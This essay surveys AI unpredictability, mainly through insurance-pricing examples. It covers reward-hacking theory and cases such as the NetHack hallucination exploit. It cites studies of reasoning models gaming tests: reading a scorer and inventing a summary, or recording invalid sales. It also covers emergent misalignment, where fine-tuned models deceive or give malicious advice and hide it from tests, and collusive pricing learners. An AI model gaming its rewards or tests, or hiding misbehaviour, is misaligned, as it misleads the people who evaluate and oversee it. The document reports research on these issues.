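B scores $10 higher than A on the stated reward but $30 lower on the true goal, so the pair of rewards is hackable. A program that moves from A to B has improved on the stated reward, which is the only measure it has.

The insurer could rule out B, perhaps by capping price increases. Both columns then rank the other three policies in the same order, with C best and D worst, so the rewards are no longer hackable. But they become hackable again if the program may also assign customers at random, half to C and half to D. This mixture earns an average of $27.50 in the first year and $92.50 over five years, which is worse than A by the stated reward but better by the true goal.

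Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a program can use every possible random policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies the same way or one gives every policy the same total. With a limited list of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. An insurer that lets its program choose among ten fixed pricing rules could therefore compare all 45 pairs of rules. But it would need to know what each rule earns over five years, and when the program starts, the insurer has only estimates.

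Leaving something out of the reward is not always harmful. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot whose owner wants it to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable, because no set of rooms can score higher than another and be worth less to her. If she rewards it only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because the robot scores more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which would be worth twice as much to her.

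*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition canonical but particularly strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make the rewards hackable, even if the disagreement is only one cent and the program would never adopt either policy. A hackable reward could therefore go wrong, but it takes experiments to find out whether it does. Skalse and colleagues describe a study in which Pan and others deliberately wrote faulty rewards for nine settings, and training led to reward hacking in five. In some such experiments, the stated and true rewards rise together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapses while the stated one keeps rising, so good early results are weak evidence that a reward is safe.

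Osei built a small example that makes the disagreement easy to see. Her simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty, and can either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor sets the reward by counting the squares that don't look dirty, up to 24. She first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. On average, the policy that covered the dirt scored 24.0 and removed none of it, while the one that carried it to the bin scored 23.9 and removed 3.6 of the four pieces.

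She then trained a deep Q-network on the sensor's reward alone, with no hint that covering dirt was worthwhile. After 500 rounds, it scored 23 and had put nothing in the bin. This is one program on one fixed layout, so it shows how reward hacking can arise, but not how often it does. An owner who looks only at the score may not notice the problem, since the policy that put dirt in the bin scored almost the same.

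### What a collection of cases can show

Most of the cases from games and laboratories come from the collection that Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026. It contains 26 cases and covers the work of more than a hundred researchers. For 16 of the cases, the scientists involved supplied new first-hand accounts. The compilers took the other ten from interviews, blog posts and papers, and sometimes asked the original researchers for more details. They looked for surprises that arose during research on something else, and mostly left out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour.

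The collection is a sequel to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which gathered similar stories from researchers who develop programs through mutation and selection. Until then, these researchers had mostly shared such stories among themselves. In one of the older cases, a team tried to keep simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by testing every mutant in isolation and discarding any that copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction rates went up anyway. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test's particular inputs, so they passed the test but reproduced quickly outside it.

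A newer case comes from NetHack, a text-based game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon. Researchers used a language model to identify what looked like progress in the game, turned its outputs into a reward, and trained a program to reach a character called the Oracle, who is found between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods had often failed at this. The software that checked for success credited the new program with reaching the Oracle in 40% of its attempts, but when the researchers watched it play, they saw that it stayed on the first level. There it looked for a monster called the yellow mold, killed it and ate it. In NetHack this causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the software counted the task as complete.

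The loophole already existed, but earlier programs had not explored the game well enough to find it. A reward that has caused no trouble with one program may therefore fail with a more capable one.

Reward hacking can also involve things outside the computer. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. They left out capacitors, which engineers would normally use to set the frequency. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its signal was not stable. The circuit had become a radio receiver. It amplified waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which were steady enough over the two thousandths of a second that the test measured. Nobody reading the circuit's specification would have expected it to depend on those computers.

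Such cases show that a particular behaviour can happen, and together they show that similar exploits arise under quite different learning methods. When researchers removed a rule that ended each attempt after a fall, a humanoid robot trained by reinforcement learning slid along on its hips. An evolutionary method had earlier produced a six-legged robot that moved on its back.

The collection cannot show how often unexpected behaviour occurs. Dharna and colleagues conclude that it is commonplace in modern AI, but nobody has counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened. The rate would be 2.6% if the 26 cases came from a thousand runs, but about one in 38,000 if they came from a million. Researchers are more likely to remember and retell a good story, which makes surprises look more common than they are. On the other hand, they cannot report cases they never noticed. The NetHack program,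 for example, would have seemed successful if nobody had watched it.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to count cases of reward hacking rather than rely on anecdotes. They ran five learning algorithms in 15 environments, recorded 15,247 training episodes and built six automatic detectors. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes by hand, and on these about 22% of the detectors' alarms were false, while the detectors missed about 18% of the real cases. For the remaining 13,091 episodes, the researchers counted an episode as hacking if at least three of their own detectors agreed, which they admit is circular. They had also designed three of the environments to bring out reward hacking, so even an accurate count would not give the rate in ordinary use.

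### Measured rates in language models

The best recent measurements concern reasoning models, which are language models that developers train with automatic verifiers and that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner tested such models in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. The models were not being trained during the tests, so any gaming came from tendencies they already had.

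In one setting, the model works in customer service and has to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. One simulated customer is friendly and another is abusive. If a model leaves out the link for 30% of abusive customers and 5% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is the difference, 25%. In another setting, a salesperson's valid sales fall short of a quota, and the model can meet it only by recording an invalid sale. A data-entry setting includes a task whose instruction file is empty. In one run, a model read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. The two programming settings each include a test that expects the wrong result, so a correct program can't pass every test.

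Every leading model gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The companies have since released newer models, so this ranking is weak evidence about their current products.

Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning is more informative. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied four pairs of models with public parameters. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first, partly by reinforcement learning. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise would turn a rate of 10% into 27%. Averaged over the settings, the increase was 301% for programming tasks and 43% for the others, perhaps because much of the training had used programming tasks.

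Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them. The researchers had no access to the leading models' training data, so they could not tell whether those models had learned to exploit similar tests during training or whether training in reasoning encourages such behaviour more generally. Giving models more room to reason raised the rate of gaming slightly on average, but every model gamed less in at least one setting.

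Reward hacking during training may also lead to other misbehaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite 2025 research in which models rewarded for exploits more often sabotaged code or human oversight, misused tools to deceive people, or pretended to accept goals that training was meant to give them. This research includes a study by MacDiarmid and others of reward hacking in the training of production models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

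Simple precautions reduced gaming in the eight settings. When the researchers told models to skip any task they could not do, the gaming rate in data entry fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still reached 7%. An instruction not to use a particular exploit cut the rate almost to zero in the sales setting but made less difference in the programming settings. The researchers could write that instruction because they had built the exploit. They expect such instructions to work less well in real use, where developers don't know every exploit in advance.

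## Why knowing the code does not tell you the decision

The developers in the March case could read every line of their pricing program but still couldn't foresee the price rise. Whether a decision is predictable depends on who is predicting it and what they know. A developer with the code, the current estimates and a computer can predict prices that a customer can't, but neither can predict a price that depends on next week's renewals.

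### Randomness, opacity and missing explanations

A program can be unpredictable without being random, having parameters that nobody can make sense of, or making a decision that nobody has explained. These are four different properties, though people often say "unpredictable" when they mean one of the other three.

One procedure starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. A child can follow these steps, and they involve no chance. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, from 27 takes 111, and from 28 takes 18. Nobody has found a formula for the number of steps, so finding it means working through them. Mathematicians have not even proved that every starting number reaches 1.

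Much remains predictable even when an algorithm chooses at random. If an insurer gives each customer a one-in-ten chance of an experimental price, about 1,000 of the next 10,000 customers will get one, and the count will almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100. Programs usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a chosen number, called the seed. A developer who knows the seed and the order in which customers arrive can work out in advance who will get an experimental price.

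An opaque model can be completely predictable too. Suppose a small neural network sets a price from the driver's age and vehicle group. With 60 ages and 40 groups there are 2,400 possible prices, and the insurer can print them all. Anyone could then look up that a particular 43-year-old driver pays $511, even though nobody could work out why from the network's parameters. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) describes this as a general feature of machine learning, where people can have every input and output and still not understand how one leads to the other.

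Predicting a decision is different from explaining it. The Dutch insurers could predict every surcharge for a house number with a letter, but they could not learn from a correlation why those households had more accidents. In the earlier example, a few lines of arithmetic fully explain why one renewal changed the preferred premium from $520 to $500, but nobody could have predicted the change without knowing how that renewal would turn out.

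Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, also treat opacity, unpredictability and continuous learning as distinct features of AI systems. The distinction matters in practice. An insurer that replaces a neural network with a readable formula makes its prices easier to explain. But if the formula changes after every sale, next month's prices are as hard to predict as before.

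### Limits of computation

Computer scientists have proved that some questions about programs cannot be answered by any general method. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will stop or run forever.

The proof supposes that such a checker exists. Somebody could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If the answer is "stops", the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. If the contrary program is given its own text, it stops exactly when the checker's answer is "runs forever", so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

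In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as ever producing a price above $2,000. For any such property, no single method can correctly decide whether every program has it or not. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites Rice's theorem as closely related to the unpredictability of intelligent systems.

Both theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but they don't prevent anyone from answering the question for a particular program, and a frozen pricing model is an easy case. A network with 60 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output performs 60 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 = 16,100 multiplications for each customer and then stops, which takes an ordinary laptop a tiny fraction of a second. The insurer can therefore predict the price by running the model before the customer gets the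 quote. Some programs may have no shortcut that is faster than running them, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, but the insurer doesn't need a shortcut when running the model takes so little time.

Questions about all possible customers can be much harder because there may be too many combinations to check. At 100,000 prices a second, checking the 12 million combinations of age, vehicle, claims history and postal area in the earlier example takes two minutes. Thirty rating factors with ten levels each make 10³⁰ combinations, and checking them at the same speed would take far longer than the age of the universe. Rice's theorem does not rule out checking them all, because the list is finite. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but accepts that they can verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe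 from its source code.

*A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems* (Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues, 2021) proves that for every learning algorithm there are datasets large enough to mislead it into accepting a model that looks like the best one but isn't. This theorem, too, has very little bearing on an insurer with a few million records, because the size of those datasets depends on the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

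### How the same code produces different models

Reading the training code doesn't reveal the trained model. A neural network usually starts with random parameters and goes through its data in a random order, and a reinforcement learner also tries actions at random. A different random seed changes all of these, so the same code can produce a different model.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary program that predicts credit scores. If its developers run the same code many times on different parts of the data, they get many models, and each person gets a range of possible scores. Where two people's ranges overlap, some models may give them the same score while others give them clearly different scores. Any one finished model always gives the same person the same score, but the code determines only the range. The score within that range depends on the training run.

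Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem in the late 2010s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of a program that controls HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with only the random seed changed between runs. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages looked like results from different algorithms, and a standard statistical test gave a 0.16% probability of such a difference arising by chance. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split is less remarkable than that figure suggests. The result was still a problem for the field because, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that the 2017 researchers had reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

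*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random numbers a program uses but does not by itself fix the result. Training again with the same seed therefore does not always reproduce the model. One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. A calculator that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most neural networks, perform thousands of additions at once and may combine the results in a different order each time.

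*On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) reports that its researchers left this variation in place because forcing a fixed order would have slowed their program. Their runs also stopped at a time limit, so a run repeated with the same seed on a faster or less busy chip could complete a different number of training rounds and end with a different model. Researchers had begun studying such causes one at a time years earlier, for example in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

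Cooper and colleagues use "stochastic" only for processes that probability theory can describe, such as a random draw with known odds. Software that picks whichever way of running the code seems fastest at the moment is non-deterministic, but nobody knows the odds of each choice. An insurer can retrain its model several times to see how much the results vary, but next year's computer may not produce the same spread.

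Measurements from 2026 suggest that results vary between runs much more on some tasks than on others. *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026) compares programs that screen medical papers. One command gave different results when run twice, even after the researchers switched off the software feature they suspected of causing the difference. In early runs of another program, changing the random seed moved its score for how much reading it saved by up to 0.28, out of a maximum of 0.95. By contrast, three training runs of a small forecasting model in *TinyCast* (2026) differed by only 0.0009 on one measure of error. Running that model on a different kind of processor and at a different numerical precision changed the results by about 0.001.

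Richman and Wüthrich (2020) trained neural networks repeatedly on French motor insurance data and averaged their predictions. The average for the whole portfolio was stable after about 20 runs. Predictions for individual policies vary more from run to run than the total does, so an insurer could be quite sure of its total expected claims but unsure what to charge a particular customer.

Two equally accurate models can also disagree about the same person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses the example of a loan that one such model would refuse and another would grant, which gives the applicant some reason to doubt the decision. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, found that models with greater capacity can be both more accurate and more consistent. In that study, passing the unstable cases to a person removed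 all the disagreement that the researchers could measure.

Some variation remains after training ends. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how a frozen language model's probabilities for the next token shift depending on the GPU and the number of requests processed together. Such a shift can change the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely.

### Learning that never settles

Even without random numbers or rounding errors, small differences can grow until they dominate the result. Suppose a program calculates each week's discount from the previous one. If x is the discount as a share of the largest one allowed, next week's share is

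4 × x × (1 − x)

The share after ten weeks is 0.04 if it starts at 0.300 and 0.62 if it starts at 0.301. An analyst who knows the formula exactly but rounds the starting value can therefore be badly wrong about the customer's discount. Mathematicians call this sensitivity chaos. It affects short forecasts much less, and after one week the two shares are still close, at 0.840 and 0.842.

Programs that learn from each other can behave chaotically even though nobody programmed them to. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock too often gives the opponent a reason to choose paper more often, which makes scissors more rewarding. If both players chose each move a third of the time, neither would have a reason to change, but players who learn from results may never reach that point. Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer analysed two such learners in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person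 game* (2002). They varied the payoffs for a tie while keeping one player's gain equal to the other's loss. With some of these payoffs, the players' habits changed chaotically, so almost identical starting habits led to quite different play later.

Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer studied larger games in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013). They gave two players many possible moves, drew the payoffs at random and used a standard model of how people learn in games. Some pairs settled down. When the players' interests were strongly opposed and they gave old results a lot of weight, their behaviour often kept changing without repeating.

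Both studies show that learners can fail to settle even when nothing outside the game changes. But the studies use idealised learning rules, and real insurance markets don't have random payoffs. Evidence from markets is needed to determine how often rival pricing programs fail to settle.

### Decisions that depend on future data

A pricing algorithm that uses continual learning bases Thursday's price partly on customer responses that arrive after Monday. If 20 customers each accept or refuse a quote between those days, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of answers. A developer could run the learning rule on every sequence and list the resulting prices. With 300 customers there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the developer could not run them all.

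Many of those sequences lead to nearly the same price, so a few thousand simulated weeks may show the likely range quite well. They can't show which week will happen, because a rival may cut its prices on Tuesday night, or a storm may make people keener to insure their cars. Studying the code more closely doesn't help the forecaster predict what customers and the market will do.

Customers respond to the program's quotes, so anyone forecasting Thursday's price has to forecast Tuesday's quotes first, then customers' responses to them, then Wednesday's quotes. A mistake in an early forecast affects all the later ones.

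### Inputs unlike the training data

Freezing the model removes this problem, but a frozen model can still surprise its developers when it meets a customer unlike any in its training data. Suppose an insurer's records contain cars worth $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, with expected claims of $400, $500 and $600. If v is the value in thousands of dollars, two formulas fit these figures perfectly:

A: 300 + 10v

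B: 300 + 10v + 0.001 × (v − 10) × (v − 20) × (v − 30)

For cars worth between $10,000 and $30,000, the formulas never differ by more than 39 cents, so no test on ordinary cars would give the insurer a reason to prefer one of them. But for a car worth $100,000, A gives $1,300 and B gives $1,804. A neural network can fit the same records in far more ways, and the random seed may determine which fit the insurer gets.

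Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that data-driven systems often perform poorly when their input differs even slightly from their training data. Image-recognition programs, for example, can fail to recognise objects in new lighting, from a new angle or against a new background. The insurer can always calculate what its model would charge for the $100,000 car, but somebody has to think of testing such a car before a customer asks to insure one.

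### Yampolskiy's proof

The obstacles so far apply to quite simple programs. Yampolskiy argues that intelligence itself creates another one. His proof concerns a superintelligence, a hypothetical system smarter than any person, and its conclusion is that nobody can predict precisely and consistently what such a system will do, even if they know its goals. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
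2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition in step 1 must be false.

The weak point is step 3, which assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could also have reached it unaided. A chess beginner with an exact copy of a frozen, deterministic chess program can predict the original's move in any position by running her copy first. She could even win a tournament by playing the copy's moves. But she is still a beginner without the copy, so step 3 is false in her case even though step 2 is true.

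A defender of the proof could reply that the beginner and her copy together are as smart as the program, so an equal made the prediction. But then step 4 no longer gives a contradiction, because the definition makes a superintelligence smarter than any person and does not cover a person who has a copy of it. The proof works only if "person" excludes such aids throughout, and it then supports the narrower conclusion that nobody can consistently predict a much more capable system by thought alone.

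That narrower conclusion is plausible, and it matters because a copy often doesn't help. The copy has to be exact, receive the same inputs as the original, and run before the original acts. If a system learns from events as they happen, the inputs arrive too late, however simple the system is.

A decision can be hard to predict even when the decision-maker is no more intelligent than the observer. Even a genius cannot predict a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move by rolling a die. Yampolskiy also quotes an argument from Arbital, an online reference work, that a program less capable than people overall may still surprise them because it searches among options people find hard to handle. The March program could therefore raise a premium unexpectedly even if it were not clever at anything else.

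### Predicting outcomes and averages

Yampolskiy's definition allows statistical prediction, and he discusses several writers who think people could know a lot about a smarter system. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would make each turn, but they expected it to play for a win. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that a superintelligence would be very good at getting what it values, so anyone who knew its values could predict roughly what kind of world it would bring about.

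This kind of prediction depends on knowing what the system actually optimizes. OpenAI's researchers could have predicted that their boat-racing program would learn to score highly, but they wrongly expected a high score to mean finishing the race. An insurer may be just as confident that its program will increase first-year profit, but not know whether it will do so by attracting careful drivers or by overcharging loyal ones.

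Averages are often predictable as well. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some processes can be predicted on a larger scale even when the details can only be worked out by running every step. Insurers depend on something similar. If each of 100,000 drivers independently has a 10% chance of making a claim this year, the insurer can't predict which drivers will claim, but the total will very probably be within 200 of 10,000.

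The accuracy of pricing models can follow a regular pattern too. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, trained several families of models on growing portions of a real motor insurance portfolio and measured how badly they predicted the number of claims in records kept out of training. He averaged five training runs with different seeds. For the best-performing family, the error L followed the curve

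L(N) ≈ 0.28749 + 1.03 × N^(−0.409)

where N is the number of records. The first number is the fitted floor, the error that more data would not remove, and each doubling of the data takes away about a quarter of the error above it. An insurer could use the curve to estimate how much another year of records would improve its model. The pattern does not hold for everything. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, gained little from additional parameters in this task and sometimes got worse.

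Researchers are now trying to automate such forecasts. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the rest of a partly finished training run. It uses 682 real runs and compares the models' predictions with the simple guess that the last measured value will stay the same.

Such forecasts concern the performance of a whole model. An insurer can use Richman's curve to forecast how much more accurate its predictions will be on average after retraining, but not which driver's premium will go up.

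### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 an accidental discovery let researchers test whether experts can predict how training will change a model's behaviour. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others had given GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, a small amount of extra training, known as fine-tuning. In the training examples, a user who seemed inexperienced asked for programming help, and the answer contained code with an undisclosed security hole.

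The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as the researchers expected, but it also began deceiving people and giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans recalls that when the researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis and explained each choice. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), it appeared in about 20% of cases with GPT-4o and about 50% with GPT-4.1.

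The misalignment disappeared when the researchers trained the model on almost the same examples with the security holes removed. But the security holes alone were not enough to cause it, because it also mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class. Evans thinks a model has to understand why the behaviour is bad, which may be why weaker models showed much less misalignment with these examples, though he says nobody fully understands the differences between models. Repeating the same training produced models that were misaligned to different degrees, and a single model could answer the same question harmlessly one time and maliciously the next.

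Before revealing the result, the researchers asked people to predict it in what Evans calls "a little survey". Respondents did not expect it, and Evans knows of no earlier theory that predicted it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also reports that experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan for it in advance. This may be the same survey. A survey taken before the result is revealed is better evidence than experts' recollections, because people who know a result tend to think they would have guessed it. But the researchers ran the survey because the result had surprised them, so experts would probably have done better on training results picked at random.

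Later experiments showed that training on things other than insecure code can cause the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B, a model with public parameters, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists other causes, including reinforcement learning with rewards that had no harmful content. Developers who check their training data for harmful examples could therefore miss the problem.

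*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers an explanation. In its experiments, a model learned to give bad advice on only one subject when the researchers added a penalty for changing its other behaviour. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in general, a solution that fitted the examples better and was more stable.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that people could have predicted much of this. They collected 822 questions that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each question was from the average representation of the training examples. After fine-tuning, another model scored how evil the answers were, from 0 to 100. The closer a question was to the training examples, the more evil the answers tended to be. Over 12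 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer questions always got higher evil scores.

This is a real but limited prediction from information available before training. For each combination, the researchers reported the layer with the strongest correlation, and their scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters, with a correlation of 0.60. They also already knew that these training sets cause misalignment. Their method predicts which questions will bring out the misalignment, but it is unclear whether anyone could have used it to recognise a dangerous training set before seeing the effect.

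Small details of the training data can make a model's behaviour harder to predict. Li and colleagues found that changing the format of the examples, such as from advice to code, while keeping their content reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect depended on differences in the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

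Even the measured rates are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research in which the rate changed substantially when different judges or thresholds scored the same answers, so a forecaster would have to predict the scoring method as well as the model's behaviour. The paper also describes the reason for the broad effect as still contested.

Testing a model before release helps only if the test questions can reveal its misbehaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and others in which additional harmless training hid the models' misalignment from general tests. The models still misbehaved when a question resembled the original training examples.

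## Pricing programs that learn to charge more than competition would allow

An insurer that tests its pricing program alone can miss behaviour that appears only when a rival's program is learning in the same market. In simulations, pairs of learning programs have settled on high prices, although they were not instructed to cooperate and could not communicate. Researchers have reproduced this result many times but disagree about what causes it and how often it happens in real markets.

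### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Imagine two insurers that sell similar travel policies, each costing $100 in expected claims. An insurer's monthly sales depend on both prices:

policies sold = 220 − 2 × own price + rival's price

If both companies charge $140, each sells 80 policies and makes a profit of $3,200. Neither can earn more by changing its own price while the other stays at $140, since charging either $139 or $141 would reduce its profit to $3,198. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and $140 is the competitive price. If both charge $160, each sells only 60 policies but makes $3,600. A single owner of both companies would choose $160, so it is called the monopoly price. Any price above $140 is supracompetitive.

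At $160, each insurer has a reason to undercut the other. By cutting its price to $145, it would sell 90 policies and make $4,050, while its rival's profit would fall to $2,700. The rival can remove this incentive by threatening to respond with a price of $140 forever. Compared with staying at $160, the undercutting insurer would then gain $450 in the first month and lose $400 in every later month. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, staying at $160 is worth $72,000 in total, while undercutting is worth $64,850.

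Many economists use "collusion" only for high prices that sellers maintain by punishing those who undercut and rewarding those who don't. High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the sellers may have failed to notice that a lower price would earn them more.

### The experiment with two Q-learning sellers

The best-known evidence comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They put two independent Q-learning programs in a simulated market and rewarded each for its own profit. The programs started with no information about demand, no instructions to collude and no way to communicate.

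Each program chose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price of about 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of about 1.93. Each unit cost 1 to produce. The state consisted of the prices both sellers had charged in the previous period, so there were 225 states. Each program kept a table of 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each state.

The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. A session ended when the price each program rated highest in each state had not changed for 100,000 periods in a row. Learning programs may never settle, but they did in nearly all of these sessions. This took from about 400,000 to several million periods, averaging 850,000 when the step size and rate of experimentation were set to middling values.

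Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. If the two travel insurers made $3,540 each, their profit gain would be 0.85. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of step size and experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each, and the average gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. The gain was smaller with three or four sellers but still substantial.

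In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the two sellers' programs settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In the rest, they charged different prices, moved through a repeating cycle of prices, or both.

### Forcing one seller to undercut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs had learned to punish each other. They waited until a pair had settled, then forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period. The other seller cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back to their earlier levels. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

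Other evidence also supports the interpretation that the threat of punishment kept prices high. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish price cuts, earned little more than competitive profits. Programs that gave little weight to future profits, and so were less affected by the threat of punishment, also earned less. When the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that 16% could come from having only 15 prices to choose from. At even lower discount factors the gain rose slightly again, which the punishment theory does not predict.

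Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the undercutting test on 1,024 pairs of programs they had trained. After one seller undercut, the other cut its price in 1,013 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both sellers returned to their earlier prices or price cycle, after 4.7 periods on average. In 92% of pairs, the seller that undercut lost more during the recovery than it had gained. These results strongly support the original observation, but the behaviour may not be punishment.

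### What the audit of frozen policies found

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze the trained policies and looked for signs of a punishment rule. They forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level instead of cutting it. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other seller still responded with a price cut, as Epivent and Lambin had found earlier in the same simulated market. This response would be odd in a cartel, which has little reason to punish a price increase. It does not rule out punishment, however, since a seller that retaliates against every price change also retaliates against undercutting.

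The return to high prices can be explained by the frozen policies, under which the last pair of prices completely determines the next pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed every pair of programs from all 225 possible starting points. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every starting point led to the same price or cycle, so those sellers would have returned to it after any disturbance. Programs with random tables returned in only 70% of trials and took nearly three times as long, so training did make a difference.

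Each program then faced a scripted seller that started at a high price and would switch permanently to the competitive price if undercut. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut it. They had never trained against such a seller, however, so this result is better evidence of how they treat unfamiliar opponents than of how they treat their usual ones. Their responses to different rival prices also correlated only weakly with the most profitable responses, with an average rank correlation of 0.18. The researchers could write working punishment rules by hand in a table of the same size, so the table itself was not the obstacle.

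Prices fell sharply when programs from different training runs were paired without further learning. An index of how far the average price had moved from the competitive price (0) towards the monopoly price (1) fell by 80%, from 0.669 for programs that had trained together to 0.134 for the new pairs. The average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53, close to the competitive 1.47. Programs that had kept prices high with one partner therefore mostly failed to do so with another.

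Calvano and colleagues had also matched the programs with new rivals, but let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Replacing a rival's program might therefore lower prices only temporarily.

The most direct evidence against the punishment theory is that the best possible strategy against a frozen partner would have raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Undercutting once and then returning to the old policy usually lowered profit, but a longer plan that took the partner's reactions into account usually raised it. Calvano and colleagues had found that about half of their sessions were in equilibrium along the usual path of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the kinds of deviation each team checked. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule,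 the available improvement was smaller, at 10.4%.

The retaliation therefore made brief undercutting unprofitable, but it could not have stopped a seller that could plan ahead. Prices stayed high because the programs stopped experimenting before they found the better strategy.

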